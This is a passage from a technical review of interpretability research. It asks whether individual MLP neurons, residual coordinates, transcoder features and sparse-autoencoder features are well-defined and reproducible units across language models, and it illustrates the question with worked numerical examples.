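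The practical part of McCann's finding holds whether or not R is exactly random. From the third layer onwards, a sparse dictionary trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant guess. After one fitted rotation, the same dictionary explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The models' activations share the same geometry, but a researcher has to rotate a direction from one model before using it in another. However, the output directions of separately trained dictionaries had cosines above 0.9 with their best matches in another model, which is hard to reconcile with random rotations, since those should have left the cosines near 0.16.

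The axes move less within one training run than between separate runs. McCann compared one layer of the same model at steps 3,000 and 143,000 and found a distance of 16.8 from the identity, which implies an average cosine of 0.72 between each axis's positions at the two steps. The random start and the early steps thus seem to determine much of where the axes lie. Consistent with this, Brown and colleagues found that neurons in the later layers of two image networks matched much better when they copied the first two blocks of one network into the other, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights.

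### Shared neurons in larger models

Residual coordinates are the hardest case for recurrence because nothing in the architecture singles them out, unlike MLP neurons, which the nonlinearity singles out. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counted how many MLP neurons recur as models grow. It compared similarly sized language models from different families, with up to 30 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of text. A neuron counted as shared if it and a neuron in the other model were each other's most correlated partner.

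The number of shared neurons rose roughly as N to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, where N is the total number of neurons. The networks studied ranged from 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a 50-fold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, for example, the number of shared neurons would grow about 10-fold over that range, so the shared fraction would fall to about a fifth of its starting value. Image models showed the same pattern. In untrained networks the method found few matches, and their number showed no trend with network size, so having more candidate neurons does not explain the growth.

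Dravid and colleagues account for the pattern with a model of limited space. They rank features by importance, which falls off as r^(−β) for the feature of rank r, and give each feature a score s_r for how strongly it dominates a single neuron. The scores are those that maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r)

with a total score no larger than a fixed multiple of N. The logarithm means that making a clean neuron cleaner brings less and less benefit. The solution is s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cut-off rank r₀, and zero beyond it. With β = 2 and r₀ = 100, for example, the feature of rank 10 has a score of 99, the one of rank 50 has a score of 3, and everything past rank 100 shares its neurons with other features.

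A neuron that one feature dominates should recur in the other network, because that network has learned the same feature. A neuron that mixes many features probably won't, because each network mixes them in its own way. The cut-off r₀ grows as N^(1/β), so at β = 2 a network needs four times as many neurons to double the number of shared ones. The measured exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. The theoretical model explains the trend only if importance follows such a power law, an assumption based on earlier theories of scaling.

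Shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest did not. In one case study, Dravid and colleagues used one shared neuron from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to pick JavaScript out of code in several languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of the JavaScript it found with the share of its selections that were JavaScript, was 0.98 out of 1. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09.

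### When a linear match forces the neurons to match

Why should neurons recur at all? Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions they have to. The theorem concerns two networks, A and B, whose layers apply ReLU, or softplus, a smoothed ReLU, to each neuron's input separately. Write z for a layer's list of neuron inputs. The networks are weakly aligned at that layer if there is a fixed matrix T and a fixed vector a such that, for every input in the task,

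z_B = T z_A + a

and T loses no information. They are strongly aligned if each neuron input in B is a multiple of a single neuron input in A. A rotated copy of a layer's inputs is always weakly aligned with the original, but usually not strongly.

If two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, they must be strongly aligned at the earlier one, provided that the task uses that layer's neurons. This is because each ReLU neuron in the earlier layer puts a bend in the next layer's inputs where the neuron's own input crosses zero. Suppose the earlier layer of network A has two neurons with inputs z₁ and z₂, and the next layer receives ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). If z₁ rises from −1 to 1 while z₂ stays at 2, the next layer's input stays at 2 until z₁ reaches zero, then climbs to 3.

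Now let B have the same inputs rotated by 45 degrees. Along the same path, B's first neuron input goes from −2.12 to −0.71 and its second from 0.71 to 2.12. The first neuron stays off and the second stays on, so everything B passes to its next layer changes along a straight line. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant cannot bend a straight line, so no linear map can make B's next layer match A's. The networks can still match after the nonlinearity only if B's neurons switch on and off at the same inputs as A's, which requires each of B's neurons to follow one of A's.

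Yamins and Nayebi call a neuron "used" if it has a nonlinear effect on the next layer over the task's inputs. A ReLU neuron's input must be above zero for some of the task's inputs and below zero for others, and it must have a non-zero outgoing weight. A neuron that switches on and off may still not count as used, because its bend can cancel with another neuron's, as in the earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

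The theorem turns these conditions into a bound. Let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of the given architecture can reach a certain loss on the task, and let d be the width of A's layer. If A reaches that loss, then

share of A's neurons with a match in B ≥ m/d

If the layer has d = 4,096 neurons and the task requires at least m = 1,000, then at least 24 per cent of the layer's neurons must match. In this theory, a task is hard if m is large, and a network is close to minimal if d is barely larger than m.

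The result depends heavily on those two assumptions. Nobody can compute m for a language model, since it is a minimum over every possible network of that architecture. Practitioners also often make networks wider than their tasks require, and the guarantee weakens in proportion. The claim that hard tasks produce privileged axes is partly true by definition, because "hard" here means that the task requires many separate nonlinear units. The proof adds that, for such tasks, a linear match between networks is enough to determine which axes they use.

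The networks must also match linearly on every input at two neighbouring layers, whereas real networks match only approximately. Yamins and Nayebi prove softer versions in which many axes remain approximately aligned despite small errors in the linear match. They also prove what they call zippering theorems, which derive a linear match at every earlier layer from a match at the final layer alone. If the assumptions held, good performance on a hard enough task would by itself determine the neurons throughout a network.

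Trained networks do not behave as if the theorem's assumptions fully held. At every width Brown and colleagues tested, the neurons of two image networks correlated far less than perfectly. In the language models that Dravid and colleagues compared, the fraction of shared neurons fell with model size, although larger models might seem more likely to solve hard tasks well, as the theorem assumes. This comparison does not test the theorem directly, because the models came from different families and they matched neurons without regard to layer. It does suggest that the theorem does not apply to most neurons in a large model, perhaps because models that pack many features into few neurons do so in different ways and so do not match linearly in the first place.

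The theorem gives no reason to expect residual coordinates to recur, since no layer applies a nonlinearity to them one at a time. De Varda and colleagues suggest that they could recur indirectly, because Adam scales each weight's update separately, which may lead a residual coordinate to receive most of its input from a few MLP neurons. The coordinate would then inherit those neurons' tuning, and would recur across models if the neurons did. They leave testing this to future work, which would have to show that the recurring coordinates are the ones that recurring neurons write to.

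## Do single neurons stand for single features?

Some neurons stand for a single feature when they are strongly active, but many respond to several unrelated ones. Finding the same neuron in several networks doesn't show that it stands for a single feature, because the networks could have learned the same mixture. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 explanations, under 2 per cent, accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation.

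A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. A neuron that researchers explain poorly isn't necessarily polysemantic, because it may track one property that they don't recognise. For example, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would become more active when the gas warmed or when it mixed with another gas, which might look like two features. But other cases are hard to explain this way, such as neurons in image networks that respond to both poetry and dice.

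### Two features in one dimension

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not at right angles. The smallest example has two features, with strengths x₁ and x₂, and a single number h to hold them. The first feature has the direction +1 and the second −1:

h = x₁ − x₂

A later layer recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Suppose each feature is active on 10 per cent of inputs, independently of the other.

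| Active features | Share of inputs | Example strengths | h | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First only | 9% | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Second only | 9% | 0 and 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 and 0.6 |
| Both | 1% | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |

The features collide on 1 per cent of inputs, and the network recovers both exactly on the rest. If an active feature is equally likely to have any strength between 0 and 1, the squared error averages 1/3 when the features collide, or 0.0033 over all inputs. If the network instead used h for the first feature alone and always output the second feature's average strength, 0.05, the error would be 0.031, about nine times as large.

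Sharing h between the two features gives a higher loss than using it for only one when each feature is active on more than about 57 per cent of inputs. If both are always active, the loss is 0.33 with sharing and 0.083 without.

The ReLU is essential here because without it, the later layer would recover the strengths 0.8 and 0 as 0.8 and −0.8. Each feature would then produce a false reading for the other even when it was active on its own.

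Elhage and colleagues studied the general case in the toy-models paper. Their networks compress a list x of n features into a shorter list h of m numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of constants. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by its importance. In the example above, W has the single row (1, −1) and b is zero.

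With five features and two dimensions, the network's solution depended on sparsity. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it represented four of them as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it arranged all five as a pentagon. A linear version of the model, without the ReLU, never represented more features than it had dimensions.

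With many dimensions, the directions can be much closer to perpendicular, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition could therefore let a real layer represent far more features than it has neurons. But Elhage and colleagues chose the toy model's features, so their experiment shows only that networks can use superposition. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

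### Superposition or a rotation?

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, if there are enough dimensions for every feature but the features lie at an angle to the neurons. For example, two gated neurons, whose activations can have either sign, might represent two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). At strength 5, the first feature produces the activations (3, 4) and the second produces (−4, 3), so both neurons respond strongly to both features. But the features are perpendicular, so they don't interfere with each other, and rotating the axes separates them exactly.

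Now put three features in the same plane, 120 degrees apart. No two axes can line up with three directions, so no rotation gives each feature an axis of its own. Elhage and colleagues express the difference through the matrix WᵀW, whose entries measure how much each feature's direction overlaps with every other's. In superposition this matrix has no inverse. For the two rotated features it is the identity matrix, which has one. For two features sharing one dimension it is

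1  −1

−1  1

which has a determinant of zero and therefore no inverse.

A researcher who finds a polysemantic neuron can't tell from that neuron alone which case applies. A rotated layer needs only the right change of axes, whereas a layer in superposition needs a longer list of directions than it has neurons. The choice of features matters too. A network can multiply x and y by using the identity

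xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A neuron that responds to x + y would look polysemantic to someone who varied x and y separately, even though the layer represents only two quantities.

### The dispute over random directions

In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron in an image network. They did the same for random directions, which mix the activations of all the neurons in a layer. The images for a random direction seemed to share a recognisable property about as often as those for a neuron. The researchers concluded that the layer's whole activation space, rather than its individual neurons, carries the meaning.

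Bau and colleagues (2017) reached a different conclusion in *Network Dissection*. They compared the image regions that activated each unit with the regions people had labelled with a concept, such as an object or a texture, and counted the units that matched a concept. When they rotated a layer of AlexNet, which left its information intact, fewer concepts had a matching unit. The decline that Godfrey and colleagues later saw in a standard ResNet-50 agrees with this result.

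The two methods measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. Images that lie far along any given direction tend to have similar activation vectors and so to resemble one another. A coherent set of top images is therefore weak evidence that an axis is special. Bau and colleagues tested the axes better by using a fixed list of concepts and comparing the same layer before and after rotation. Their result still doesn't show that every neuron has one meaning, since a few single-meaning neurons among many polysemantic ones would produce the same decline after rotation.

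### Circuits made of neurons

Many researchers studying language models turned from neurons to sparse dictionaries. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that part of the case against neurons came from measuring the wrong quantities. They searched the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for circuits, which are small sets of units that suffice for a particular behaviour.

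Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers scored every unit by its estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' scores, took the highest-scoring units as the circuit and replaced all other units' activations with their averages. If m is the average difference between the verbs' scores, then

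faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every unit has its average activation. Suppose the full model prefers "have" by 4 points, and the preference disappears when every unit is averaged. A circuit that preserves 3.8 points has a faithfulness of 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula but averages out the circuit and keeps everything else. If 0.2 points remain, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

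Earlier work had often used the MLP's outputs as its neuron baseline. The MLP adds these outputs to the residual stream after the down-projection, so their axes are the stream's axes. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before the down-projection, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller at comparable faithfulness and completeness. They found a similar reduction in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

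The two measurements are only one matrix apart, but that matrix spreads each neuron's effect over thousands of numbers. Suppose a neuron with activation 5 has a value vector with 100 entries of 0.1, and the model reads its preference for "have" along the same direction. The neuron raises the preference by

5 × 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5

One neuron accounts for all of this effect. In the output, each of the 100 coordinates changes by 0.5 and contributes 0.05 to the preference, so preserving 95 per cent of the effect takes 95 coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer's output has 4,096 coordinates, and there is no reason to expect a typical value vector to line up with any of them.

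Rotating the output axes would not solve the problem, because the layer has 14,336 neurons and only 4,096 output axes. The effects of different neurons also add up in each output coordinate, so averaging out a coordinate disturbs all of those effects.

Arora and colleagues also found that the neurons' scores had longer tails, so a few neurons accounted for more of the effect. The highest-scoring neurons were spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring outputs were concentrated in the last two. The researchers suggest that neurons do better because the architecture privileges their basis. Repeating the test with the activations rotated before the down-projection would check this more directly, because the outputs differ from the activations in number as well as in axes.

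A better way of scoring units made the circuits smaller still. Arora and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients, which estimates a unit's effect at several points between its activation on the original sentence and its activation on one with the other grammatical number. They then used RelP, which calculates all the effects in one pass while holding the attention weights, normalisation factors and gate functions fixed at their values on the original sentence. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as few as with features from sparse autoencoders, a type of sparse dictionary that reconstructs activation vectors. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token position, and the 200 counts a neuron separately at each position.

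Even in a small circuit, a neuron may stand for more than one feature. In one of the agreement circuits, a neuron in layer 17 was active on plural nouns in several languages, which is consistent with a single feature. Another, in layer 30, had positive activations at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative activations on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. This neuron would be easier to interpret if the two signs were treated as separate units, as the structure of gated neurons suggests.

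Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From the circuit's 257 neurons, they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as neurons for Texas and neurons for saying a capital. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's most likely answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, led the model to name other state capitals. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron's activation switched the answer from the capital to the state.

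These interventions show that single neurons can have interpretable effects. But a group's label doesn't always fit every neuron in it. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the group for saying Austin responds to words ending in "un". The researchers had also removed 12 neurons that were active in almost every circuit, and they acknowledge the circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

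### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons were poor units, we would not expect a method that learns better ones from scratch to rediscover them. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that imitates an MLP. It takes the MLP's input, computes the activations of a large set of learned features, keeps only a few active, and adds up their output directions to predict the MLP's output. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the output. These correspond to a neuron's key and value vectors.

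Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 publicly available transcoders with the MLPs they imitate. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder is close to the input direction of a neuron and its decoder is close to the output direction of the same neuron. Both cosine similarities have to exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7. A gated neuron has one input direction for each sign of its activation, so they compare the encoder with each of them.

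Such a match is very unlikely by chance. In a stream with 2,560 entries, the best cosine between a random direction and 20,480 others would typically be about 0.08. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features also form a distinct cluster, although the cutoff that best separates them from the rest varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

The table gives their results for four Gemma 3 models, at a threshold of 0.6 and at one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. Every transcoder has about 262,000 features.

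| Model size | Neurons in the layer | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Neuron features as a share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| 12 billion | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| 27 billion | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

Neuron features make up a minority of every dictionary but most of its activations, because on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary grows with model size, which Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute to larger models having more neurons per layer but the same number of dictionary features.

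Neuron features' share of activations is less robust. With a threshold of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model's layers, the share is 48, 53, 43 and 55 per cent for the same four models, with no clear trend. By this measure, it exceeds half in seven of the 13 transcoders, and the lowest share is 14 per cent, in a small Qwen model.

Neuron features are also much rarer in early layers. They account for 27, 22, 12 and 22 per cent of activations in the first half of the four Gemma models. Their share is higher in the second half of the model for 11 of the 13 transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest this may be because neurons in early layers are more polysemantic, so transcoders benefit less from copying them.

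Similar weights don't guarantee similar activations, so the researchers also tested how well a neuron's activation predicted whether a matching feature was active, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect prediction). Among pairs with very similar decoders, the median score was 0.32 when the cosine between the encoders was 0.5 to 0.7, 0.96 when it was 0.7 to 0.85, and higher above that. Some features that count as neuron features at the 0.6 threshold may therefore track their neurons poorly.

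### Which features survive a new random start?

Shabalin and Piotrowski next trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, varying only the random starting weights within each pair. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

| Features in the dictionary | Shared between the two runs | Neuron features | Both |
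|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred at every dictionary size. Conversely, most shared features were neuron features in every dictionary except the largest, where 48 per cent were. Even a million-feature dictionary had only about 22,000 shared features, close to the layer's 20,480 candidate units (two for each neuron).

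These transcoders used the TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. The results were different with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own activation threshold. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features had about 67,000 shared features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least four in five shared features matched no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what the unmatched features are. Their result supports neurons as stable units, but it doesn't show that neurons are the only ones.

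The instability of the other TopK features may also be partly due to training. The encoders of neuron features ended training almost perpendicular to their random starting directions, while those of other features often barely moved and had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions. Features that stay near a random start will differ between runs, whatever the MLP computes. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most active features moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

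### Reconstruction and replacement

A substitute for an MLP can be judged by how accurately it reproduces the MLP's output or by how well it preserves the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested both by using the MLP itself as a small transcoder. On each token they kept only the 32 to 128 most active neurons and set the rest to zero. They measured reconstruction by the share of the output's variance left unexplained, and replacement by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original and new predictions, which is zero when they are identical.

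In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons at first left more than 100 per cent of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The researchers then trained one matrix to correct the pruned output, which amounts to adjusting all the value vectors together. After that, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, although their reconstructions were still worse. The same pattern appeared in other models.

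The comparison suggests that part of what transcoders reconstruct makes little difference to the model's predictions. But the comparison favours the neurons, because their correction matrix was trained partly on the KL divergence, whereas transcoders are usually trained only to reconstruct the output. Giving the transcoders a similar correction would make the test fairer.

Separately, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the real MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input. They computed a matrix of these responses for each and measured the similarity between the two matrices, where 1 is a perfect match. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the remaining features scored only about 0.05.

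An experiment on addition is more ambiguous. Other researchers had found that Llama 3.1 8B relies on 28 neurons in one layer to add numbers, and that switching them off lowers its accuracy from about 94 per cent to 24 per cent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same subspace as those neurons. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6 per cent.

Of these features, 63 closely matched a neuron, and removing only those reduced accuracy to 75.2 per cent. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artefacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy much further than removing the 63, so the other 24 must be able to support addition when the neuron features are missing.

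### What single neurons miss

Single neurons fail most clearly at detecting pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and looked in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best detected each one. The test sentences included near misses with only one of the two words. The best neuron separated the phrase from the near misses with an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer. The AUC is the chance that a random example with the phrase scores higher than a random one without it. The best transcoder feature scored 0.96 to 0.99.

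The difference was much larger in the text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This text contained the target phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases for transcoder features and 0.0 per cent for neurons. A neuron could therefore help to distinguish "social security" from "social" followed by another word while responding most strongly to something else.

Eight neurons together reached an AUC of at least 0.98 in the same model, so the layer contained the information, but spread over several neurons. Superposition would predict this for features that are individually rare, although the test alone can't show that the model uses the phrases as features. The transcoders' advantage also depended on how they were trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the chosen features responded most strongly to the right phrase in 21.7 per cent of cases with one training method and in 2.6 per cent with another.

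For broader concepts, however, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best single neuron matched or beat the best transcoder feature in all eight models they compared. They used 113 classification tasks, including sentiment, programming languages and toxicity. The neuron's average advantage in AUC ranged from 0.011 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.071 for Gemma 2 2B. But a neuron that merely correlates with a concept can do well on these tasks, so the scores do not show that it stands for the concept.

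Sort tests address this more directly. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed an AI judge ten text excerpts that activated one unit, ten that activated another, and one more that belonged to one of the two. The judge had to say which unit the last excerpt belonged to, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They ran the test first with the ten excerpts that activated each unit most strongly, then with ten drawn from across its whole range of activation.

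Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features at the top of the activation range but noticeably worse across the whole range. Many neurons therefore have a clear meaning at high activations and a less clear one at lower activations. Even the clear meaning at high activations may be misleading, because Szegedy and colleagues found that the strongest examples for a random direction can also look coherent.

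### Splitting a neuron

Researchers can try to split a neuron that mixes several features. The simplest splits separate positive from negative activations and ignore weak ones. Transcoders often make a similar split. In the Gemma layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied most closely, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

Splitting a neuron's activations by range does not always isolate one feature, because even the strongest activations can represent several. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to words that sound alike, such as "red" and "ted". When plotted, the first neuron's 4,096 strongest activations formed separate clusters for "red", for transparency and clarity, and for displaying, among others.

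One transcoder feature's strongest responses were all to "red". Its decoder was close to a weighted sum of the neurons' value vectors, mainly 0.68 times that of the red and transparent neuron plus 0.38 times that of the colour neuron. With two smaller terms included, the sum had a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the red and transparent neuron alone. The colour neuron seems to separate the red cases from the transparent ones.

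Another way to split a neuron is to tilt its input direction. Suppose a neuron with the input direction (1, 0) gives 3 for both (3, 2) and (3, −2), which carry different features. Two new units with the directions (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) would give 4 and 2 for the first input, and 2 and 4 for the second. Keeping only the stronger unit for each input separates the two inputs, even though both units' directions still include the original one.

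Shabalin and Piotrowski built a transcoder on this principle. Each neuron has 16 features for each sign of its activation, and these can be active only when the neuron is among the most active in its layer. A feature's input direction is the neuron's direction plus a learned adjustment. This design increased the unexplained variance by only 0.026 compared with an ordinary transcoder. A second design allowed features to combine neurons by adding a training term that pulled each feature towards a mixture of its four closest ones. It increased the unexplained variance by 0.018 and made the model's predictions less accurate.

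Ordinary transcoders already come close to splitting neurons. When one of their features was active, the neuron with the most similar direction was among the 128 most active neurons about 64 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. A standard clustering method grouped the other neurons' activations from the times when a given neuron was active, and an AI judge could tell these groups apart about as well as those from the transcoders.

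It is less clear whether a few other neurons define each group. In a harder version of the test, the judge saw only examples for the four neurons closest to each group. The ordinary transcoder and the clustering method did best, ahead of the two designs meant to tie features to neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also noted informally that some of a neuron's activations belong to no recognisable group, so even a good split may leave part of the neuron's range unexplained.

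## Are learned features and subspaces better defined than neurons?

Learned features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but the network does not determine them as fully. The features and subspaces researchers find depend partly on how they search. Some subspaces are more reproducible than the individual directions within them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. One neuron was polysemantic, responding to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The researchers had previously tried to avoid such neurons by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, but the neurons remained polysemantic.

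A toy case shows why. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally likely and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though one neuron with two states leaves no room for superposition.

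Bricken and colleagues then left the model as it was and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations. This is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a combination of a few learned directions. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E has a row for each feature in the dictionary and produces f, the list of feature strengths. Each column of the decoder matrix D is the direction of one feature, with length 1, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The lists b and c hold constants. Training minimises

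loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + ...)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. TopK dictionaries replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features.

Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct (3, 4) exactly by using strengths of 3 and 4 along the two coordinate axes, which incurs a penalty of 7λ. It can also use a strength of 5 along (0.6, 0.8), which incurs a penalty of only 5λ. If many activation vectors lie in that direction, training therefore favours a dictionary with a feature for it. Without the penalty, a dictionary of the coordinate axes and their opposites would reconstruct every vector perfectly but reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

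The loss does not depend on the network's axes. If we apply the same rotation to the activation vectors, the rows of E and the columns of D, every strength and error stays the same. Sparse autoencoders can therefore search for directions in the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They preferred a simple encoder partly because a more powerful search might recover features that the model could not access. They took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

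### How dictionary size and sparsity change the features

A larger dictionary often divides a feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the one-layer model, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Nothing in the model determines whether one or three is the right number.

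The sparsity penalty can also cause a general feature to stay inactive on some inputs it should cover, an effect known as absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word. Suppose the model represents "lion" with two perpendicular directions, one for the initial letter and one for the animal, each at strength 1. Using two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector at strength 1.41, with a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours a "lion" feature that includes the initial letter, even if the model represents the letter in the same way for every word.

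Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate a related problem with coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but two of them are active on every input. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, one for each combination, such as blue squares, so only one is active at a time. This dictionary is sparser, but it doesn't show that colour and shape vary separately.

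### Are dictionary features canonical?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes. If adding a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary was missing information. If the error rises, the two dictionaries already represented the same information. They used eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features from layer 8 of the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and two from Gemma 2 2B.

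Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary (a cosine similarity below 0.7 with all of its directions) tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature dictionary. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's average error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error rose about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52.

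"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta" dictionary had 2,304 directions and used about four of them to reconstruct each feature. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

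The experiment gives stronger evidence that the original features are not basic units than that their parts are. The meta dictionary explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions, and the researchers chose its size and sparsity. Its directions resembled those of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 features, which suggests that the large dictionary had combined features that smaller ones keep apart. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary size that suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

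### Dictionaries trained from different random starts

Two dictionaries of the same size and sparsity can learn different features in separate training runs. Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

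Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for dictionaries with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unshared features had clear descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Dictionaries that were larger or had more active features overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. By contrast, about nine in ten of the transcoder features that Shabalin and Piotrowski matched to neurons recurred.

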